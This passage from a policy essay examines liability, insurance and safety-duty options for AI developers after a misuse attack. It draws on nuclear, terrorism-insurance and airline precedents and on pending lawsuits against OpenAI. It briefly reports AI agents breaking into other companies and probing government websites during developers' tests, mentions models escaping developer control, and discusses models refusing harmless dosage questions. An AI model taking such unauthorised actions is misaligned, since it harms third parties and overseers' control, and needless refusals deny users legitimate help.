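| Senate talks | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | The model is unsafe; details not settled |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |
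| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Department of Commerce's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the two named acts. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte. The paper also describes a much more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

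Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft in Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce.

The draft's conditions for halting a model are narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. By that description, the government could not use the power against a model that was helping people make chemical weapons. Even after someone had used a model in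 an attack, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that another disaster was likely soon before it could halt the model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these limits. The June order came in a letter from the Department of Commerce, with no judge involved, and concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Under the draft, the department would have had to prove its case in court first. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's argument in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But a judge who needed several days to decide could be too slow if a model was helping people plan more attacks.

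Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the bill's approach lax and warns that developers might pay their own evaluators. The airlines' record supports that concern, because they had little reason to pay their screening firms for better work.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder. He called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, but he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act (AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The Secretary of Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act without first going to a judge, and that difference probably matters more than the casualty threshold. An earlier draft of the act also defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Broadband Breakfast's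 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

### What the November elections changed

Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate on 3 November. From January 2027 they will run every committee and can compel executives to testify without the president's agreement or any Republican votes. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request is not binding.

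Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by refusing to end debate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted and all the Democrats agreed, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

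The National Law Review reports that the Democrats differ over licensing, liability and taxes. They have also argued over who should be in charge. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee heads were protective of their own powers. Cruz opposed the committee but hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

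The Democrats' last Senate majority is a discouraging precedent for restricting AI companies. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) recalls that bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed while Chuck Schumer led the Senate, despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed the Republicans for walking away from talks, while Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame his decision to hold nine private forums with technology executives and others. Senate Democrats chose him to lead them again on 1 December 2026.

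States could pass stricter laws without facing Trump's veto or a Senate filibuster, and their attorneys general could sue developers under existing laws. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won the attorney general's office in five more states.

### Accidents and attacks

One objection is that the 2026 incidents are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a misuse attack. They were accidents, and Baker Botts found no reports of widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion in the developers' disclosures. The incidents also led to few binding federal rules. If Congress could not pass a safety bill after agents had broken into other companies and probed government websites, it might not pass one after an attack either.

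Congress did little after harms that most voters never felt, but that is weak evidence of what it would do after thousands of deaths. The National Law Review expects comprehensive legislation to remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident", and a mass-casualty attack would be one. Within ten weeks of 11 September, Congress took airport screening away from the airlines, which had run it for decades.

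Lawmakers in a hurry could also draw on proposals already written, such as the Hawley-Murphy bill, the CLAIM Act, Blackburn's draft and several plans for halting models. Most of these would restrict developers, though some would also protect them from state laws. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus that intends to quickly determine the causes of any AI incident and advise Congress on its response.

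The difference between an accident and an attack is harder to dismiss. In the agent incidents, the developers' own software did the damage during their own tests. After an attack, people would have a terrorist to hate and perhaps a foreign government to punish, and developers would say the country needed their help to fight back. Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing were already more worried about falling behind China than about the companies' agents. The public might then direct its anger at the attackers, and the government might treat developers more like the airlines.

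Officials can restrict an industry before they decide whether to blame it. The FAA grounded the airlines on the morning of 11 September, without waiting to learn what they had done wrong, and let them fly again as airports tightened security. Similarly, in June 2026 the Department of Commerce stopped access to Anthropic's models, then restored it after the company promised to deal with the security risks. Such an order could come within hours of an attack, long before Congress decided whether to rescue AI companies or let them be sued.

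## The case for trading limited liability for insurance and safety duties

Governments could protect and restrict AI companies with the same law. It could limit what a developer owes after someone misuses its AI in an attack and, in return, require the developer to carry insurance and meet safety duties before any attack happens.

Congress capped the airlines' liability two months before it passed the law on airport security. The rescue's main conditions were financial, such as pay limits and warrants, and no airline had to improve its security to keep its cap. By the time Congress wrote security rules, it had already given the airlines most of what they wanted.

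Supporters of a trade would set the terms before an attack. A company can't buy insurance for an attack that has already happened, and a safety duty imposed afterward can't prevent it. Lawmakers would also have months to work out details that Congress settled in a week in 2001. Three American laws already combine protection with duties, one for nuclear power and two for terrorism.

### The nuclear industry's pool

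The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers the public's claims after an accident at a commercial nuclear plant. According to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Act encouraged private investment by limiting what each plant's owner could owe. The money for victims comes in layers:

1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
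2. If the damage is greater, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each.
3. Above that, the owners owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but not to pay any particular amount.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor operators split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million for each of the 95 reactors counted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). If the damage is $30 billion, the two layers pay $15.5 billion and victims have no guaranteed source for almost half their losses. The commission puts the pool at more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a surcharge of up to 5% that the Act allows on the second layer, which would bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

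Nuclear plant owners have a reason to watch one another, since each would have to help pay for another's accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. The institute once got a utility's two top executives removed by showing the board and the regulator the warnings the executives had ignored.

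In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should stay responsible even when other people misuse their systems. They point to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm done by outsiders if they failed to take adequate security measures.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. With today's 95 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an incident about every four years, and the government's about one every two centuries. The insurers' figure was roughly right. Critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit.

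But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every plant, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout works for a start-up that provides AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, though he did the research before he joined.

A bigger problem with the comparison is bargaining power. In 1957 investors wanted a limit on liability before they would pay for reactors. AI developers have already raised enormous sums and released their models without such a limit, so Congress has less to offer them and may have to require insurance even if they don't want the trade.

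### Sharing terrorism losses

Insurers lost $32.5 billion on the September 11 attacks, according to Trout, and then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Building projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover. Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing their losses if an attack is large enough.

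The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains how the government would share the losses:

1. The Secretary of the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism, which requires losses of more than $5 million.
2. The year's total losses from terrorism must exceed $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the types of insurance that TRIA covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible.
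5. Federal help stops increasing once insured losses reach $100 billion.

For example, if an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums faces $1.2 billion of claims, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million. If losses are below a level set by law, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance, so other businesses eventually share the cost.

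Congress has gradually moved more of the risk to insurers. GAO found that their deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a 2015 law doubled the $100 million threshold for federal help in stages and cut the government's share from 85% to 80%.

TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September without opposition. The two bills differ (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026), so both chambers still have to agree on one text. If they don't agree before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (WilmerHale, *Lame Duck, High Stakes*, 2026), both bills will lapse.

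The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029 and require the Secretary to announce within 30 days that a review had begun. The final decision would be due within another 90 days, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (2026). Speed could matter after a misuse attack, because until the Secretary decided, insurers would not know whether the government would share their losses.

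TRIA's record is evidence that a federal promise keeps insurers in the market. Because no attack has ever triggered TRIA, its record is not evidence that the government would pay promptly or that $100 billion would be enough. In one exercise, insurers modelled an attack on nuclear plants that caused more than $240 billion of losses.

TRIA would help some victims of a misuse attack even if Congress passed no new law, because it applies to terrorism whatever tools the terrorists use. But insurers pay only what their existing policies cover. A business whose policy excluded biological weapons would get nothing after a biological attack. TRIA also doesn't cap what an AI developer owes or require it to make its models safer.

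The annual exercise in the Treasury's terrorism insurance programme may be more useful to AI policy than the programme's loss sharing. Each year the Treasury invents an attack and makes insurers estimate what it would cost them (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware against a large cloud provider. Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. This would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. It would produce better estimates of how much damage an attack might do, but insurers would still have to guess how likely one was.

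### Approval before protection

The SAFETY Act, also passed in November 2002, offers limited liability to companies that sell anti-terrorism products. Makers of screening equipment, for instance, feared that a single attack could ruin them if their machines failed to stop it.

A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the product works and is safe. If the department approves the product, it decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount is also the most the seller can owe if terrorists attack where the product is in use. Victims can't claim punitive damages, and they can't sue the seller's customers or suppliers over the product's failure. A higher level of approval gives the seller a further defence that usually defeats the claim, unless the seller deceived the department.

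Suppose the department requires a scanner company to carry $50 million of insurance, and a bomber gets past its scanner and does $1 billion of damage. Even if the scanner was badly made, victims can collect no more than $50 million from the company.

This is less generous to victims than Price-Anderson because no industry pool backs the seller. But it corrects two faults in the airlines' cap under section 408. An official looks at the product before giving any protection, and the seller can't lower its cap by choosing to buy less insurance.

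The Act itself would rarely cover a frontier model, which is not an anti-terrorism product. But Congress could copy its method by offering a liability cap to developers whose models had passed a safety review. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which developers would get a cap if a federal body certified their safety practices. Approval is harder to apply to models than to scanners, because a scanner changes little from year to year, while a developer may replace its model within months. If the approval covered later versions automatically, the cap would protect models that nobody had examined, but otherwise developers would need a new review for almost every release.

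### A proposal for AI developers

Trout's 2024 paper adapts the nuclear system to AI. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of weapon, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer's liability would be:

- **strict**, so victims would not have to prove carelessness;
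- **exclusive**, so they would claim only from the developer and not from, say, a business that had built a product on its model;
- **limited**, with a cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

The developer would also have to buy insurance. One of Trout's reasons is the judgment-proof problem. Another is that he expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they will have taken risks that others avoided. A premium makes them pay something for that danger every year, whatever they believe about it.

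Strict liability would have removed the question of fault from the airline litigation. Workers' compensation laws made a similar change for factory injuries in the 1910s. Trout writes that once employers were clearly liable, their insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machines and other changes in industry must also have contributed.

Victims of a misuse attack would still have to prove that the model caused their losses. If a terrorist had used both a model and a chemistry textbook, a court would have to decide how much difference the model made. A strict liability law would need its own test for this. It could start with "materially enabled", the phrase in the rejected Illinois liability shield, but courts would have to work out what that means.

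### What the cap does for victims

A liability cap can leave victims better off if it comes with compulsory insurance. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of assets that victims could reach and buys no insurance under unlimited liability. Under Trout's system, the law caps its liability at $30 billion and requires it to insure the full amount. The table shows what victims collect in each case, in billions of dollars, assuming the developer is liable and ignoring legal costs.

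| Damage | Unlimited liability, no insurance | $30 billion cap, fully insured | Unlimited liability, $30 billion of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If an attack causes $25 billion of damage, victims recover all their losses under the cap but only 40% under unlimited liability. The real gap could be wider, because a developer's shares and equipment might lose most of their value after an attack.

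But the last column shows that the victims benefit from the insurance, not from the cap. If the law required the same insurance and left liability unlimited, the victims would get another $10 billion in the worst case. Trout answers that without a cap the premiums would be prohibitive. That is only partly convincing, because an insurer that has promised $30 billion can't lose more than that on the policy, even if its customer owes $100 billion.

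The better argument for the cap is that it keeps the developer in business and lets its investors know the most they could lose. That may benefit the public if hospitals and banks depend on the developer. The cap may also be needed to get the industry to accept compulsory insurance.

The example also depends on the developer being worth less than the cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would just make them do less. Yet investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion in 2026, and Alphabet and Microsoft have far larger businesses to lose. A $200 billion cap could protect such companies from damages they could afford, like the airline with $4 billion of damages in the earlier example. $200 billion is also more than twelve times the whole nuclear pool, so private insurers probably couldn't cover even that.

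### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance could pay victims and still make attacks more likely, because insured companies have less reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from this problem, known as moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting its customers, charging more for risky behaviour, or refusing cover to companies without basic safeguards. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

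How much an insurer's supervision helps depends on how careful the company was before it had insurance. A company that already expected to pay for all the harm it caused would gain little. Trout thinks an AI developer is more likely to be taking too little care, because it is racing its rivals and could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. It may also expect the government to rescue it, a problem economists call charity hazard. The airline grants of 2001 could encourage that expectation.

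To illustrate the effect of an insurance premium, suppose the developer with $10 billion of assets faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $25 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $125 million | Yes |
| Uninsured developer | $50 million | No |
| Insured developer, if the premium falls with the risk | $125 million | Yes |
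| Insured developer, if the premium stays the same | Nothing | No |

The uninsured developer ignores the safeguard because it can't lose more than $10 billion, however large the attack. A fully insured developer whose premium reflects the risk would buy the safeguard. But if the insurer doesn't notice the safeguard, or can't tell whether it works, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to buy it.

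Trout concludes from economic theory and past cases that insurers are most useful for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by going elsewhere, but a person killed in a chemical attack may never have used the model. He recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and leads the main developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also bar developers from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would never leave the company and nobody independent would check it.

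He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law. Cyber insurers have sometimes put saving money ahead of preventing attacks. After some hacks, they have provided lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, so that there would be no evidence of negligence. This made another attack more likely. Strict liability would partly remove this incentive.

### Making competitors pay

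Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should pay damages until its money runs out, and that the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

This resembles the nuclear industry's second layer, but Friedman's article sets no ceiling on what each company might owe. He hopes developers would share safety tools, agree on common standards and press reckless rivals to be more careful, because they would have to pay for those rivals' mistakes. Developers also understand the technology far better than a regulator or an ordinary insurer. Making the developer responsible for the harm pay first, until it has nothing left, should keep moral hazard low.

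The weakness is that there are only a few frontier developers. If an attack did $100 billion of damage and the responsible developer had $10 billion, its rivals would owe the other $90 billion. Three rivals with $10 billion each would all be ruined, and victims would still be $60 billion short. The nuclear industry avoids this by spreading the bill over 95 reactors and limiting each one's share.

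If developers shared the bill without a cap, one company's failure could therefore bring down the whole industry, just when lenders were most frightened. Fear of an industry-wide collapse led Congress to rescue the airlines, so a government that wanted to avoid an AI bailout would do better to limit each developer's share. Friedman does consider keeping a failing developer in business if its collapse would make everyone less safe, with its rivals' payments treated as loans.

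### Unlimited liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor who criticised the Illinois shield, wants developers to face strict liability without a cap. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the threat of a later lawsuit can't deter developers from risking the worst catastrophes, because the damage would be more than anyone could pay for and there might be no working courts left. Weil would use punitive damages to make developers pay for those risks earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse.

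In a simplified version:

punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller harm

Suppose that each year a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping with one that does $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger attack is $10 million a year. If a court adds $1 billion of punitive damages whenever the smaller attack happens, the developer's expected liability also rises by $10 million a year. This gives the developer a reason to prevent the larger attack, even though it could never pay for the damage.

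Of these proposals, only Weil's makes developers pay for a disaster that hasn't happened. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, for example, but a court following Weil could have asked how much worse it might have been. But the method depends on smaller harms coming first. If the first successful attack is the catastrophe, there will have been no earlier case in which to make the developer pay.

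Weil also supports compulsory insurance, so he and Trout disagree mainly about the cap. Trout thinks developers need a cap to get affordable insurance. Weil's position is stronger for a developer that could pay more than the cap than for a start-up that would lose all its assets to one large award.

### When insurers can't price the risk

All these arguments get weaker if nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. Trout's system has the most obvious problem, because it requires developers to buy insurance that insurers might refuse to sell. If they did, the government would have to stop frontier development, lower the requirement or provide the insurance itself.

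A government insurer could charge too little, as the FAA's war-risk programme did. Taxpayers would then bear the risk, and developers would have little reason to reduce it.

Trout replies that insurers don't need a precise price for each model. A crude premium based on a developer's size would still make rapid expansion more expensive. He adds that insurers can test an AI system by attacking it themselves, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor. Some insurers now check customers' computer security continuously, so they have begun to cope with fast-changing risks.

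Those answers work well for accidents but are less convincing for a misuse attack. A test can show whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but not how many people want to make one or how many will succeed. Trout expects AI insurers to deal with fewer intelligent opponents than cyber insurers do, but a misuse attack involves one by definition. The insurers who judged the risk of nuclear accidents so well in the 1970s were not trying to predict terrorists, and after 2001 their industry would not cover terrorism on normal terms without federal help.

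A liability cap modeled on the SAFETY Act's would shrink if insurers withdrew. The Act doesn't let the Department of Homeland Security require sellers to carry more insurance than they can reasonably buy, and it limits their liability to the required amount. Victims would therefore have the least protection against the risks that insurers were most reluctant to cover.

Friedman's plan can raise money without an insurer, because developers pay after the attack. But his formula would need to measure how risky each developer is, and computing power and revenue mostly measure size. If the formula used only those two, a developer that had spent heavily on safeguards would owe as much as a careless one of the same size, and its best way to lower its share would be to shrink.

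Under Weil's plan, judges and juries would make the estimate instead. In the 1970s, the nuclear insurers' and the government's estimates of the chance of a serious incident differed by a factor of fifty. An error that large in the example above would change the punitive damages from $1 billion to either $50 billion or $20 million. The higher award would bankrupt the developer with $10 billion, and the lower one would hardly affect it. Insurance might not help with the higher award, since some states, including New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages.

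Unlike insurance pricing, safety duties don't depend on knowing the yearly chance of a chemical attack. A law can simply require developers to test whether their models help people make chemical weapons, and to fix the ones that do. Trout accepts that insurance can't replace regulation. If a developer asks for a liability cap before insurers can price its risks, lawmakers should ask for more safety duties in return, because they can't count on an insurer to make the developer careful.

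## Where the three views part: blame, ruin and dependence

After a misuse attack, a government could rescue the developer, restrict it or make it accept a trade. The choice would probably depend on how much the developer was to blame, whether the claims would ruin it, and how badly the country needed it. In September 2001, the airlines may have been to blame and may have faced ruin, and the country would have found it very hard to do without them. An AI developer could differ from the airlines in all three respects.

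### Blame: when a developer answers for a user's crime

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers today. A victim of a misuse attack would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, and that the developer should have foreseen and guarded against the attacker's crime.

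RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for non-lawyers, covers both great harm that AI models cause themselves and great harm that people use them to cause. In misuse cases, the attacker's crime gives the developer an extra defence.

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, explains that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, whether or not they have a contract with it. But a judge can rule that a company owed no duty because it was doing something ordinary and useful. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have a driving licence.

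Ramakrishnan thinks some misuse of AI should be treated the same way. A model might teach coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet, or make email so efficient that a criminal can infect more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay in either case just because it released the model. But he also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never answer for misuse. A developer could be negligent if it releases a very dangerous capability without proper safeguards or fails to protect a model from theft.

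Negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage much more than against purely financial loss, which it imposes a duty to avoid only in narrow circumstances. If a criminal used an AI model to steal $2 billion from bank accounts, the victims might therefore have no claim against even a careless developer. A misuse attack that killed people would not raise this problem.

### The Florida lawsuits

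The most relevant lawsuits so far concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later added that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

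The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, developers elsewhere will cite the ruling after any larger attack.

OpenAI's argument about foresight is good if the court asks whether the company could have predicted this gunman, but much weaker if the question is whether it could have predicted that some user would plan a shooting. Judge Hellerstein took the broader approach in 2003, when he ruled that airlines owed a duty to people on the ground, but a Florida court doesn't have to follow him. A developer that runs its own model also has records of what users asked. If its systems had flagged an attacker's questions about nerve agents and nobody had acted, it could hardly claim it had no warning.

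Two earlier rulings let cases against chatbot developers continue, but neither decided what a developer owes to people its users attack. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had consulted ChatGPT before killing his mother and himself, continue its case against OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the judge was deciding only whether this case could run alongside another in state court. The state case may matter more for misuse attacks because it concerns the death of the user's victim, his mother.

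Developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from claims over what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that the law is generally thought not to cover generative AI, because the developer's model helps to produce the content.

### Causation and strict liability

Causation may be the hardest part for victims to prove, because they would have to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, made the difference. Suppose an attacker gets the recipe for a poison from a badly protected model, but could have found the same recipe in a freely downloadable one. The developer would argue that with better safeguards in place, he would just have used the other model. That argument is much weaker if he spent weeks using the developer's model to correct his mistakes in a way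 no other available model could.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts generally apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. Courts are also reluctant to apply it to common activities, and he expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove causation.

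Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability on policy grounds. A developer receives only part of the benefit of a useful answer, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm. It might then make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine, because a few users would misuse the answer. Weil would solve this by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse the dosage question, and a subsidy for each useful answer would be very hard to run.

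This leaves victims to prove that the developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo points out that this is hard while the industry has few settled standards. Anat Lior thinks courts could sometimes infer fault from what happened, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. That inference works better for an obvious malfunction than for a model that answered a harmless-looking question from someone who hid his purpose.

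### A developer's own warnings as evidence

A developer's risk reports could help victims prove that it foresaw the harm and was careless. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that people could use AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. American courts generally let victims use a company's own statements against it. A general warning would show that Anthropic knew about this kind of danger, but not that it had handled it badly. Victims would have a much stronger case if a developer's internal test showed that a safeguard often failed and the developer released the product without fixing it.

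A record of thorough tests and prompt repairs could instead help the developer persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies on them to do. He wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure that risks are investigated. Disclosure rules also help, because a company selling shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks. Shareholders could sue it if it left out a warning for fear of helping future victims sue.

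The evidence on blame moderately favours people who expect restriction. A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests and watch for danger, and the largest developers have described the danger in writing. A Florida ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty would weaken this conclusion, as would proof that an attacker had used a freely downloadable model on his own computer, where its maker could neither see nor stop him. The ruling would also weaken the case for a liability shield, because a developer that owes victims no duty doesn't need that protection.

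### Ruin: what an attack would cost

Suppose a biological attack kills 3,000 people, about as many as died on 11 September. Courts award $10 million for each death, roughly the average amount sought by the families who sued the airlines. Property owners and businesses lose another $20 billion, so the total is $50 billion.

The table compares that attack with a smaller and a larger one. The cyberattack costs as much as NotPetya, malicious software that did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, according to Trout. The other losses are assumptions. The table leaves out injuries, punitive damages and legal costs.

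| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Larger biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Damages for deaths | 0 | $30 billion | $500 billion |
| Property and business losses | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion |
| Compared with Anthropic's $131 billion | 8% | 38% | 458% |

The $131 billion is the money Anthropic had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. Anthropic made the prospectus public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, before its first public sale of shares.

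On these figures Anthropic could pay for the $50 billion attack and have $81 billion left. The bill might also be much smaller. The property owners who settled in 2009 accepted about 27 cents on the dollar, and at that rate $50 billion of claims would cost $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's income also looks healthier than the headlines suggest. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting rule about securities that convert into shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts its revenue at $16.29 billion and its operating loss, which excludes that charge, at $693 million.

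The bigger threat to Anthropic is the money it has promised suppliers. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade, though some deals are conditional. One contract, with SpaceXAI, is due to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If customers stopped paying after an attack, the remaining $81 billion would cover that contract alone for about 26 months, and Anthropic would have many other bills to pay.

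Investors could also leave quickly. Some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion shortly before the planned sale, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a Reuters report in the Arizona Daily Star. The report doesn't name those investors, so these figures are less certain than the ones in the prospectus. But if they are right, Anthropic's valuation fell by about $500 billion in a week without any attack, which is ten times the cost of the $50 billion attack. Frightened investors could therefore do Anthropic more harm than the damages.

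### A laboratory with a rich parent

Google and Meta could pay victims from businesses that have little to do with frontier AI, such as advertising. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in late 2026, nearly twice the $50 billion cost of the attack. A company like that could close its AI division and stay in business, whereas Anthropic would have little left without its models.

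Victims might not be able to reach all of that money. A parent company generally doesn't owe the debts of a subsidiary, so it would matter which company had trained and released the model. If the parent did the work itself, its other businesses would be exposed to victims' claims. For a company this rich, a liability cap would mostly protect shareholders.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

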